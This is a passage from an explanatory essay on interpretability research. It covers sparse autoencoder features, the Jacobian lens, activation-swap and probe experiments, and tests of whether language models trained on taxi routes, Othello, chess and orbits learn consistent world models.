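The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few features. Suppose λ is 5 and a feature with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 2, so the penalty is 10. If the feature reduces the squared error from 30 to 15, the total falls by 5 and the feature is worth using. If it reduces the error only to 24, the total rises by 4.

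In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active for a token on average, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any analysis of the features therefore misses up to 35% of the variance.

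Many features respond to places. Templeton and colleagues found features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, and many country features are active even when a text describes the country without naming it. Their best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

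Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that this gives a false sense of security, because most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations occur on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that the feature activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They reply that the strongest activations have the most influence on the output. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to control the model, but counting every activation as a reference to the bridge would greatly overestimate how often the model represents it.

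### Boroughs without a feature

Templeton and colleagues also checked how completely the features covered lists of concepts, such as the boroughs of London. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and noted the five features most active at the last token. The model then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists would not count as a feature for Richard Feynman, but one for such physicists and especially Feynman would just qualify.

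When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 had none.

To find out why some concepts had no feature, they took 100–200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. Common names almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a name had an even chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which are those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so a city needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens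 to have an even chance. If N'Djamena appeared once in 100 million tokens, an autoencoder would need about 100 million live features to have an even chance of including one for it.

The training objective explains this pattern, because a feature reduces the loss only when its concept appears. Suppose a feature reduces the loss by 5 units each time. Over a million tokens, the average reduction is 5 units if the concept appears once per million tokens, but only 0.1 units if it appears once per 50 million. An autoencoder with a limited number of features therefore reaches a lower loss by using them for common concepts.

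A borough without its own feature can still have a distinct representation. Templeton and colleagues point out that one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The model might represent Barking and Dagenham in the same way, with one feature for east London and others for its industry and history.

### Counting features to measure allocation

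The number of features found for each country or city is an unreliable measure of a model's internal allocation because it depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder. The table shows how the features for San Francisco multiplied as Templeton and colleagues trained larger autoencoders on the same model. Still, a feature count wouldn't depend on the wording of a prompt, and it could reveal interests that later training had suppressed in the output.

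| Features in the autoencoder | Live features | Features for San Francisco | San Francisco features per million live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 2 | 0.7 |
| 33.6 million | about 12 million | 11 | 0.9 |

The count rises from 1 to 11 although the model is the same. The share of live features hardly changes, which suggests that shares are safer to report than counts. But these figures are for a single well-known city. The share for a rare place would jump from zero when the autoencoder grew past the threshold and gained its first feature for that place.

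An autoencoder's features also depend on the text used to train it. If a researcher trained one on Chadian newspapers, it would presumably have more features for Chadian towns and fewer for San Francisco, even though the language model hadn't changed. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on text much like the model's own pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether the features came from the autoencoder's training text or the model's. To compare two models, a researcher should train both autoencoders on the same text. Within one model, dividing each place's share of features by its share of mentions in that text would help show which places have more features than their frequency explains.

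Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find one true set of features, which would require separate training runs to agree. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize such agreement. It measures agreement by pairing up features from different runs and averaging the similarity of the pairs, with 1 meaning identical. One type of autoencoder scored about 0.97 on artificial data under ideal conditions and about 0.80 on the activations of real language models. The paper treats 0.80 as encouraging evidence that careful training can produce fairly consistent features. But agreement also depended on how often a concept occurred. It is probably lower for rare concepts, in which case counts for small countries would be the least reliable.

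The shape of a representation can also affect how many features an autoencoder uses for it. If models represent location on a curved surface, as the earlier evidence suggests, an autoencoder could approximate that surface with many features, each covering a small patch. Those features would then be unavailable for rarer concepts. Ten features for the western United States might reflect the curve of the surface there rather than ten separate concepts.

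### Reading out words the model could say

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder have to work out what each feature means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) starts from the vocabulary instead. For each token, it looks for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

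If h is an activation vector at some layer, a small change to h changes the final-layer vectors for that token and for the tokens after it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect at many positions in 1,000 prompts and averaged the results into a matrix J. The score of a token w is then

s(w) = e(w)·norm(Jh),

where e(w) is the output vector for w, as in the earlier formula for token probabilities, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The words with the highest scores describe the activation. The averaging matters because in a single prompt, an activation might affect the output for reasons peculiar to that text. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. At any one token, only about 25 of the word directions are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

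The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. To test whether the model uses this concept to answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would become 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the expected answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

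Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested probes on 90 two-step questions with an unstated intermediate answer, such as China. They built a probe direction for each intermediate answer without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that answer and subtracting the average over all the intermediate answers. They then split each direction into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

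| Part of the probe direction | Share of its variance | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced by lens directions | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | about 85–90% | 6% |

The probe direction therefore affected the answer mainly through the lens directions, and the remainder, which made up most of it, had little effect. A probe can be accurate because it reads this remainder, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe reads.

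The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because Gurnee and colleagues chose its directions for their effect on the output. It is therefore unsurprising that editing them changes the output. The changes to intermediate steps are stronger evidence, since neither "spider" nor "China" appears in the model's answer.

The method can also sort autoencoder features. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction align with the lens directions and the rest mostly track syntax and other bookkeeping. A researcher measuring how a model divides its concepts among places should therefore exclude bookkeeping features from the total.

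In the strongest version of the test, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't need these representations to recall simple facts. However, the same intervention reduced Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of open-answer trivia questions, to well below Haiku 4.5's normal score. The conclusion therefore seems to hold better for recognising a fact among several options than for producing it unaided.

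The standard lens's main weakness for geography is that it only covers concepts with a single-token name. It can detect "France" but not "N'Djamena" if the tokeniser splits the name. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer names, but until a researcher has tested these on the places in question, a town's absence from the readout is not evidence that the model does not use it.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the representations already exist in a base model and affect its output, so later training doesn't create them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are not public, but they can apply the method to open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

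### Editing beakers and boards

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) is an earlier example of work using interventions of this kind. Li, Nye and Andreas trained two language models, BART and T5, on texts that describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The models' task was to predict the next instruction. A linear probe on T5's activations gave the final contents correctly for 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% when assuming that nothing had changed since the start.

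They then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, then emptied the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the matching activations from the second text. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but the combined activations should represent both as empty. If the model uses this information, the next instruction it writes shouldn't use either beaker.

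| Source of the activations | Instructions consistent with both beakers being empty, BART | Same, T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that drains the first beaker | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Text that drains the second beaker | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Combined | 57.7% | 75.4% |

Even a perfect edit would not reach 100%, because the models sometimes wrote about using a beaker that the text had emptied. With unedited activations, T5's output was consistent with the beaker being empty 93.0% of the time for one text and 87.2% for the other. If errors about the two beakers are independent, a perfect edit would give about 81%, so T5's 75.4% is close to the best possible result. The same calculation gives 84% for BART, but its actual result was much lower.

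The edit replaced everything the model had computed at those tokens. It therefore shows that these activations encode a beaker's state and that this information affects the output, but not that the model uses the same directions as the probe. Li, Nye and Andreas add that the experiment does not show whether a model's mistakes come from errors in its representation of the beakers.

Researchers later made a more targeted edit in Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They trained probes to identify the piece on each square from the model's activations, then changed the activations until a probe's output changed to a different piece on one square. In most cases, the model's predicted moves then fitted the edited board.

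Othello suits this test because a single piece can decide whether a move is legal. To make a legal move, a player has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one already on the board. If a row contains a black piece, a white piece and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square, but changing the white piece to black means that row no longer allows the move. Researchers can therefore predict exactly how editing the board should change the output, which they can't do with a text about beakers.

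The experiment also showed how much a probe's labels matter. In a footnote, Templeton and colleagues recall that researchers disputed whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. Researchers had assumed that the features would be "black" and "white", but the model represents pieces as belonging to the current player or the other player. Templeton and colleagues note that an autoencoder wouldn't have needed this assumption. Adversarial game sequences can still make the model fail, so a successful edit doesn't guarantee that it will follow the board in every game.

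### Swapping one country for another

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens method to countries in prompts such as "the capital of France is". They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", using the same swap for each question. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. This is better evidence than a single changed answer, because a direction that only made the model say "Beijing" could not also change the language to Chinese.

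Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with four countries, four months, four animals and four numbers, asking four kinds of question about each. Of 192 swaps, 76 (40%) made the predicted answer the most likely one, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. To explain the poor results for numbers, they suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside these representations, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

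In another experiment, they replaced the country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors, and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model therefore seems to treat a country's identity at this stage as a choice between alternatives rather than a position on a map, which would more naturally allow intermediate values. However, they measured only movement along the line between the two countries, so they would not have detected a shift towards a third.

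Attempts to steer a model towards a place have also had mixed results. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also steered with directions computed from the few examples they had used to identify certain features. This usually failed to change the output as expected, even where the autoencoder feature worked. A probe trained on thousands of examples might do better.

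None of these edits changes only a place's location. Swapping France for China changes the capital, the language, the food and the location together, so the model can give the right answers without an internal map.

### Mosaics of two prompts

New information given in the prompt makes it easier to test whether a model represents relations as a single map or as a list of separate links. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave models two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relations that followed from them. They tested 11 open-weight models with 600 million to 70 billion parameters in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters mostly answered well, even when the names were random three-letter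 strings, so the models can't have relied on associations with those names.

Qin and colleagues recorded a model's activations at every token and layer as it read two different prompts, then combined parts of the two recordings into a "mosaic". They kept the mosaic fixed and asked the model a question. The answer showed which relations the model could recover from the combined activations.

Qin and colleagues used one mosaic to test how a model attaches a name to a relation. The second prompt was "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve". If the activations for a daughter's name contain a tag such as "has mother Daisy", the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. If they contain only the name and its role in the family, Eve should take over Beth's role, and the model should answer that her mother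 is Alice.

The model's answers matched the second prediction. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second half of the prompt still said that Beth had a daughter called Carol. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model represents the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second as one role in the family. Storing the order of the words, or two unconnected mother–daughter pairs, would not explain these answers.

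They next asked how the activations combine a name with its role. The simplest possibility is addition,

a(n, s) ≈ φ(n) + ψ(s),

where a is the activation for name n in role s, φ(n) depends only on the name and ψ(s) only on the role. In that case, the difference between one name's activations in two roles should work for any other name. Qin and colleagues computed this difference from one set of prompts, then added it to one person's activations in another prompt and subtracted it from another person's. In most settings, the model answered as if the two people had exchanged roles.

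Another mosaic tests whether the model uses a network of links or a system of coordinates. With coordinates, the model would work out each person's position as it reads, so the activations for Carol would already contain her position relative to Alice. With links, they would contain only her relation to Beth, and the model would combine the two relations when it answered. Qin and colleagues used a second prompt that differed only in the first relation, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They replaced the part of the original recording from "has daughter" in the second statement through "Carol" with the same part of the second prompt's recording.

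| Activations | Beth's relation to Alice | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Daughter | Granddaughter |
| Second prompt | Mother | Sister |
| Mosaic, if the model stores links | Daughter | Granddaughter |
| Mosaic, if the model stores coordinates | Daughter | Sister |

The answers generally matched "granddaughter", so the models mainly stored pairwise links and combined them when asked. But some answers, especially about family trees, shifted towards the coordinate prediction, and a few closely matched it. Qin and colleagues also found traces of the earlier relation in the activations for the later one. They don't know why models use this information for some questions and not others.

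This result may not apply to geography. If it did, a model told that town B is east of town A and that town C is north of B would store those two links and work out that C is north-east of A only when asked. The tasks didn't include positions in two dimensions, where coordinates would save more work, and each prompt contained only two relations. Tehenan and colleagues reported that models encode and use the positions of objects in described scenes, so the form of the representation may depend on the task.

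The result also concerns information in the prompt, not what a model learned about Chad and Niger in pretraining. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that models store facts learned in training as attributes attached to a name, which their first mosaic ruled out for new relations. A model could therefore store coordinates for real cities and a list of links for towns in a story.

In their last experiment, Qin and colleagues edited the stored links between names and roles. In an attention head, each token produces a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which contains the information they retrieve. They found that some of these pairs lead from a name to its role and others from a role back to its name. When they replaced the values that led from Alice's role to her name with those for Daisy, the model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. A model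 that retrieves each direction of a relation separately can therefore contradict itself even when the relations it has stored contain no errors.

### Moving N'Djamena north

To test whether a model uses the latitude that a probe finds, a researcher could move a city on the probe's map and leave its other properties alone. If w contains the probe's weights for latitude, the smallest edit that raises its reading by Δ degrees is

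h′ = h + Δ w / ‖w‖².

With Δ = 20, the probe would read N'Djamena's latitude as about 32° N, north of Cairo, instead of 12° N. The researcher could then ask the model which of the two cities is further north and which other capitals are near N'Djamena. The model's answers about the official languages and the currency should stay the same.

If only the answers about location changed, that would be good evidence that the model uses something like latitude for these questions. If the answer about languages changed as well, the edit might just have made the model treat N'Djamena as a typical North African city. The researcher should also try random edits of the same size, since any large disturbance can change an answer. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, puts the network in a state that ordinary text never produces, so we may learn little from the result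 about how the network normally works.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. The model might not use latitude to compare cities, perhaps because it remembers that Cairo is in the north of Africa and N'Djamena isn't. The probe's direction could also be wrong, as with the large part of the China probe that hardly affected the answers. Or the original latitude might remain at other tokens, and later layers could recover it from there. Applying the edit at every mention of the city and in several layers would make such recovery less likely.

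A failed edit is more informative when the same edit works on another question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language the text didn't name, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. Before the swap, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks. The edit changed the first two answers, so it can't simply have been too weak or aimed in the wrong direction. The model must have another way of keeping track of the language when it writes.

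## Testing whether the model's picture of the world is consistent

A model that represents the same fact in two ways, as Claude seems to have done with the language of a passage, can contradict itself. To find contradictions systematically, researchers need a domain whose rules are fully known, so that a program can check every answer. Most experiments on consistency therefore train a small model from scratch on sequences of turns through a street map or moves in a board game.

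### Nearly always right about the next step

The usual test gives a model the moves of a game so far and checks whether its most likely next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model has learned all the rules if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a model that is right in nearly every case may still have learned almost none of them.

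Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model that picks columns at random nearly always makes a legal move, because no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible positions. A researcher would have to follow the game for many moves to notice that the model has no information about the board.

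### Two tests on three junctions

Imagine a town with three junctions and three one-way streets. Junction A is in the west, C is in the east, and B is between them, slightly to the north. The streets lead east from A to B, east from B to C, and west from C back to A. Every trip starts at A, so the trip EEWE (east, east, west, east) ends at B.

East is the only legal turn at A and the only legal turn at B, so distinguishing the two junctions requires looking at the second turn as well. EE is legal from A, and EW is legal from B.

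Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that end in the same place. The distinction test checks whether the model accepts different continuations, where it should, after histories that end in different places. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

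The table shows the test results for two invented models. Model 1 uses only the last turn. After west it accepts east, and after east it accepts either direction. Model 2 follows the map correctly for one lap, then continues as if it were one junction behind.

| History | Junction reached | Legal next two turns | Accepted by Model 1 | Accepted by Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | B | EW | EE, EW, WE | EW |
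| EEWE | B | EW | EE, EW, WE | EE |
| EEW | A | EE | EE, EW | EE |

Model 1 passes the compression test because it accepts the same continuations after both histories that end at B, but it fails the distinction test between A and B because it accepts EE at both. Model 2 distinguishes EEW from E correctly but fails the compression test because it treats the two histories that end at B differently. Model 2's next turn is legal in all three rows, so the usual test would find no error.

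The compression score for a pair of histories is 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. The distinction test has two scores, recall and precision. Recall is measured on the shortest continuations that are legal from the first place but not the second. It is the share of these that the model accepts after the first history but not the second. Precision is measured on the shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not the second. It is the share of these that are legal from the first place but not the second. With A as the first place and B as the second, EE is the only continuation that counts for recall. Model 1's recall is 0 and Model 2's is 1.

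### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan. They placed the start and end points of real taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination, a list of compass directions and a marker for the end of the trip. They trained separate models on the shortest routes between these points, on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and on random walks through the same streets. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

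All three models did well at their task. For pairs of start and destination not in the training data, 96–99% of their routes were possible on the real map. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The two new tests gave a very different result.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections a linear probe identified | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
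|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations, even in the models that failed both tests. But those models still continued differently depending on how they had reached the intersection.

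The compression score is strict. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations and failed the pair if the model accepted even a single turn after one history but not the other. If each continuation had 50 turns, a mismatch at about one turn in 2,200 would fail half the pairs. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare errors. The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.79, and its distinction scores stayed close to 1. The two models trained on shortest routes did poorly at every threshold.

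### The map implied by the routes

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their true positions and generated 6,400 routes between random points. A program then followed each route along real streets for as long as it could. When the model turned where no street existed, the program added the one that let it follow the rest of the route for longest. It allowed only a few streets to leave each intersection and limited their length.

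The map for the random-walk model contained many streets that don't exist. Some headed northwest from an intersection, according to the model's directions, but led to a point further east. Others would have needed bridges over the streets they crossed. The program still couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

A model with a correct map might also produce false streets if it made occasional mistakes. Vafa and colleagues tested this by taking correct routes and changing a direction in as many of them as the model got wrong. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was, which suggests that the model's errors were more than occasional mistakes. But the comparison is imperfect because a model that has made one wrong turn may make several more, while the altered routes returned to the correct directions.

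Random pairs of points were also harder for the models than the pairs they had trained on, and only 65–80% of the routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues found similar false streets when they used the usual pairs, though they needed 50,000 routes for that map. The false streets are those that would have to exist to make the routes possible, so the network need not store anything like the reconstructed map.

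### Detours

To test whether these errors matter to a driver who only wants a route, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if a street were closed. A route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of routes that were valid at each probability of replacing a turn.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
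| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the data had about 39 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would contain a detour. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount. This suggests that one unexpected turn was usually enough to make the model fail.

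The training data are a likely explanation. Shortest routes never include a driver going the wrong way and recovering, whereas random walks go the wrong way constantly. The compression test also used random histories, which put the models trained on shortest routes at a disadvantage. That seems fair for a test of whether a model has learned the street map, because the streets are the same however the driver arrived.

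Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. The championship model had a compression score of 0.00, and the other model had a score of 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own moves, 5% of the championship model's games remained legal, compared with 97% of the other model's. A trained network can therefore come close to passing these tests.

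### Learning a new task from a few examples

Pretrained models are rarely used only for the task they were trained on, so *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model generalizes when it learns something new, using a method called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to extrapolate when its examples fit more than one.

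To run the test on the three-junction map, a researcher would give each junction a random label, for example 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, then fine-tune the model to predict the label from a few histories. If the model has learned the map, it should give E and EEWE the same label, even if only one was among the examples. The researcher would repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores. The first measures how consistently the model gives the same label to histories that end in the same place, and the second measures whether it gives different labels to different places as often as it should. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

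For Othello, the state is the whole board. After pretraining on 20 million games, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, pretraining did not make the network more likely to use the board in new tasks.

Vafa and colleagues looked for a simpler pattern the models might be using instead. They found that models were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. On the three-junction map, this would mean confusing A and B, where east is the only legal turn. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Predicting the next move requires knowing only which moves are legal, so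 training may have done little to make the model represent the rest of the board.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known experiment in the same paper tests whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

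They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. Its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search never found this law. One of the formulas it returned was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

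That comparison favors the simple method, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the transformer could hardly infer it from the positions. But the difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain the failure in our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each sequence so that the masses cancelled out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

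"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" concludes that the model applies a different law to each sample of solar systems, because a search for a formula that fits the model's predictions returned a different one for each of five samples. That conclusion is too strong, since all five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions, so the search settled on a different poor fit each time. The evidence that the model failed to learn Newton's law is much stronger than the evidence about what it learned instead.

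*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and makes it the main question. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a different kind of network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

### Searching for an illegal move

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches directly for rare errors that averages over ordinary games can miss. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on lists of moves, using six sets of games and four training methods. A program then played White against each model. On each turn, it played the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model's top choice was illegal at any point in the game.

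Each attack started from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games. The table shows results for models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Attack succeeds with random legal moves | Attack succeeds with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 97.2% |
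| 16 million played by people | 99.85% | 11% | about 39% |

If errors were independent, a model that made legal moves 99.86% of the time would break the rules in about 10% of games in which it moved 75 times. The search made it break the rules in 97% of games. Even random moves led to rule-breaking in far more than 10% of games, probably in part because these games could run past 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Many models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point.

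In about half the successes against the model trained on 10 million random games, the model predicted that the game was over when it wasn't. This is still an error about the rules, but a milder one than moving a rook diagonally.

The model trained on human games looks much safer, but Balogh and Jelasity doubted that it had learned the rules better, because it had learned to predict sensible moves, which keep the game close to positions it has seen. To test this, they started games with random moves. The search then succeeded in 67% of games after 20 such moves and in 86% after 60. Like the taxi model trained on shortest routes, this model did best on sequences similar to its training data.

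The search doesn't need a probability threshold, which is an advantage over the compression and distinction tests. It can prove that a model breaks the rules, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model never will. It also doesn't penalise a model for ignoring legal moves.

### Accurate probes in models that break the rules

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether an accurate board probe indicates that a model follows the rules. They trained some models both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. With 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rounded to 100%. The search still succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the extra training.

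They then tried a different attack, choosing the moves that made the probe misread the board as badly as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have led to many illegal moves. Against the model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, the attack worked in 54% of games, less often than random moves did. When the model did make an illegal move, it was usually also illegal on the board that the probe had read.

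Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes recover have a limited causal role in the models' predictions. This is convincing for their probes, but these read only the last layer, after which the network just turns the final vector into token probabilities. A model could use the board in its middle layers and leave a readable but unused copy in the last one. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the Othello interventions described earlier, which changed a model's moves by editing its activations. Together, the two results mean that even a very accurate probe can't replace a test of the model's behaviour.

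### Sixty million people on an island

There is no complete set of rules to test a general-purpose model against, but some requests contain a constraint that anyone can check. For example, Janowicz and colleagues invented an island nation of 60 million people, which they suggested calling Novaterra. The populations of its 30 largest cities can't add up to more than 60 million.

If the largest city has P people and the others follow the rank-size rule, the 30 cities together have

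P × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) ≈ 3.995 P

people. This total can't exceed 60 million, so P can't exceed about 15 million, and even that would leave nobody to live in smaller towns or the countryside. If half the population lived outside the 30 cities, the largest would have about 7.5 million.

All 25 lists exceeded the limit. Many did so before the tenth city, and in those lists the first nine cities averaged more than 6.6 million people each. If those cities had followed the rank-size rule, the largest would have had over 21 million.

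These totals are good evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence about the model's knowledge of geography, because a model could have a sound idea of how city sizes vary and still fail to keep a running total as it writes. A researcher could separate these two problems by asking for each city's share of the population instead of its size, or by having a program show the model how many people are left after each city. If the lists then became plausible, the errors came mostly from failing to track the total.

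### How much consistency to expect

One reply to these results is that a partial model of the world can still be useful. The taxi model trained on shortest routes would give a driver good directions on most days. The Othello models also learned more than their inductive bias scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. Li and colleagues define a world model by what is inside a network, so they could also accept that a network contains one even if its output is sometimes inconsistent.

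This is a good reason not to treat the tests as pass or fail. But ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to where a partial model will fail. The taxi models were almost equally good at ordinary routes, and only testing them with detours showed which one a driver could rely on when a street was closed.

Another reply is that people's mental maps are inconsistent too. Many people assume that Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, although Reno is further west. We don't conclude that they have no map of the United States, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect consistency from a model. Still, a taxi driver who reaches a familiar corner by an unusual route usually still knows which streets leave it. The studies of taxi routes, Othello and chess didn't give people the same tests, so they can't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

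For today's chatbots, the most important objection is that results from small models trained on one kind of sequence may not apply to large ones. A model trained only on taxi directions has to infer every street from them. A large language model is also trained on descriptions of streets, explanations of chess rules and textbooks on gravity, so it has more ways to learn the same structure.

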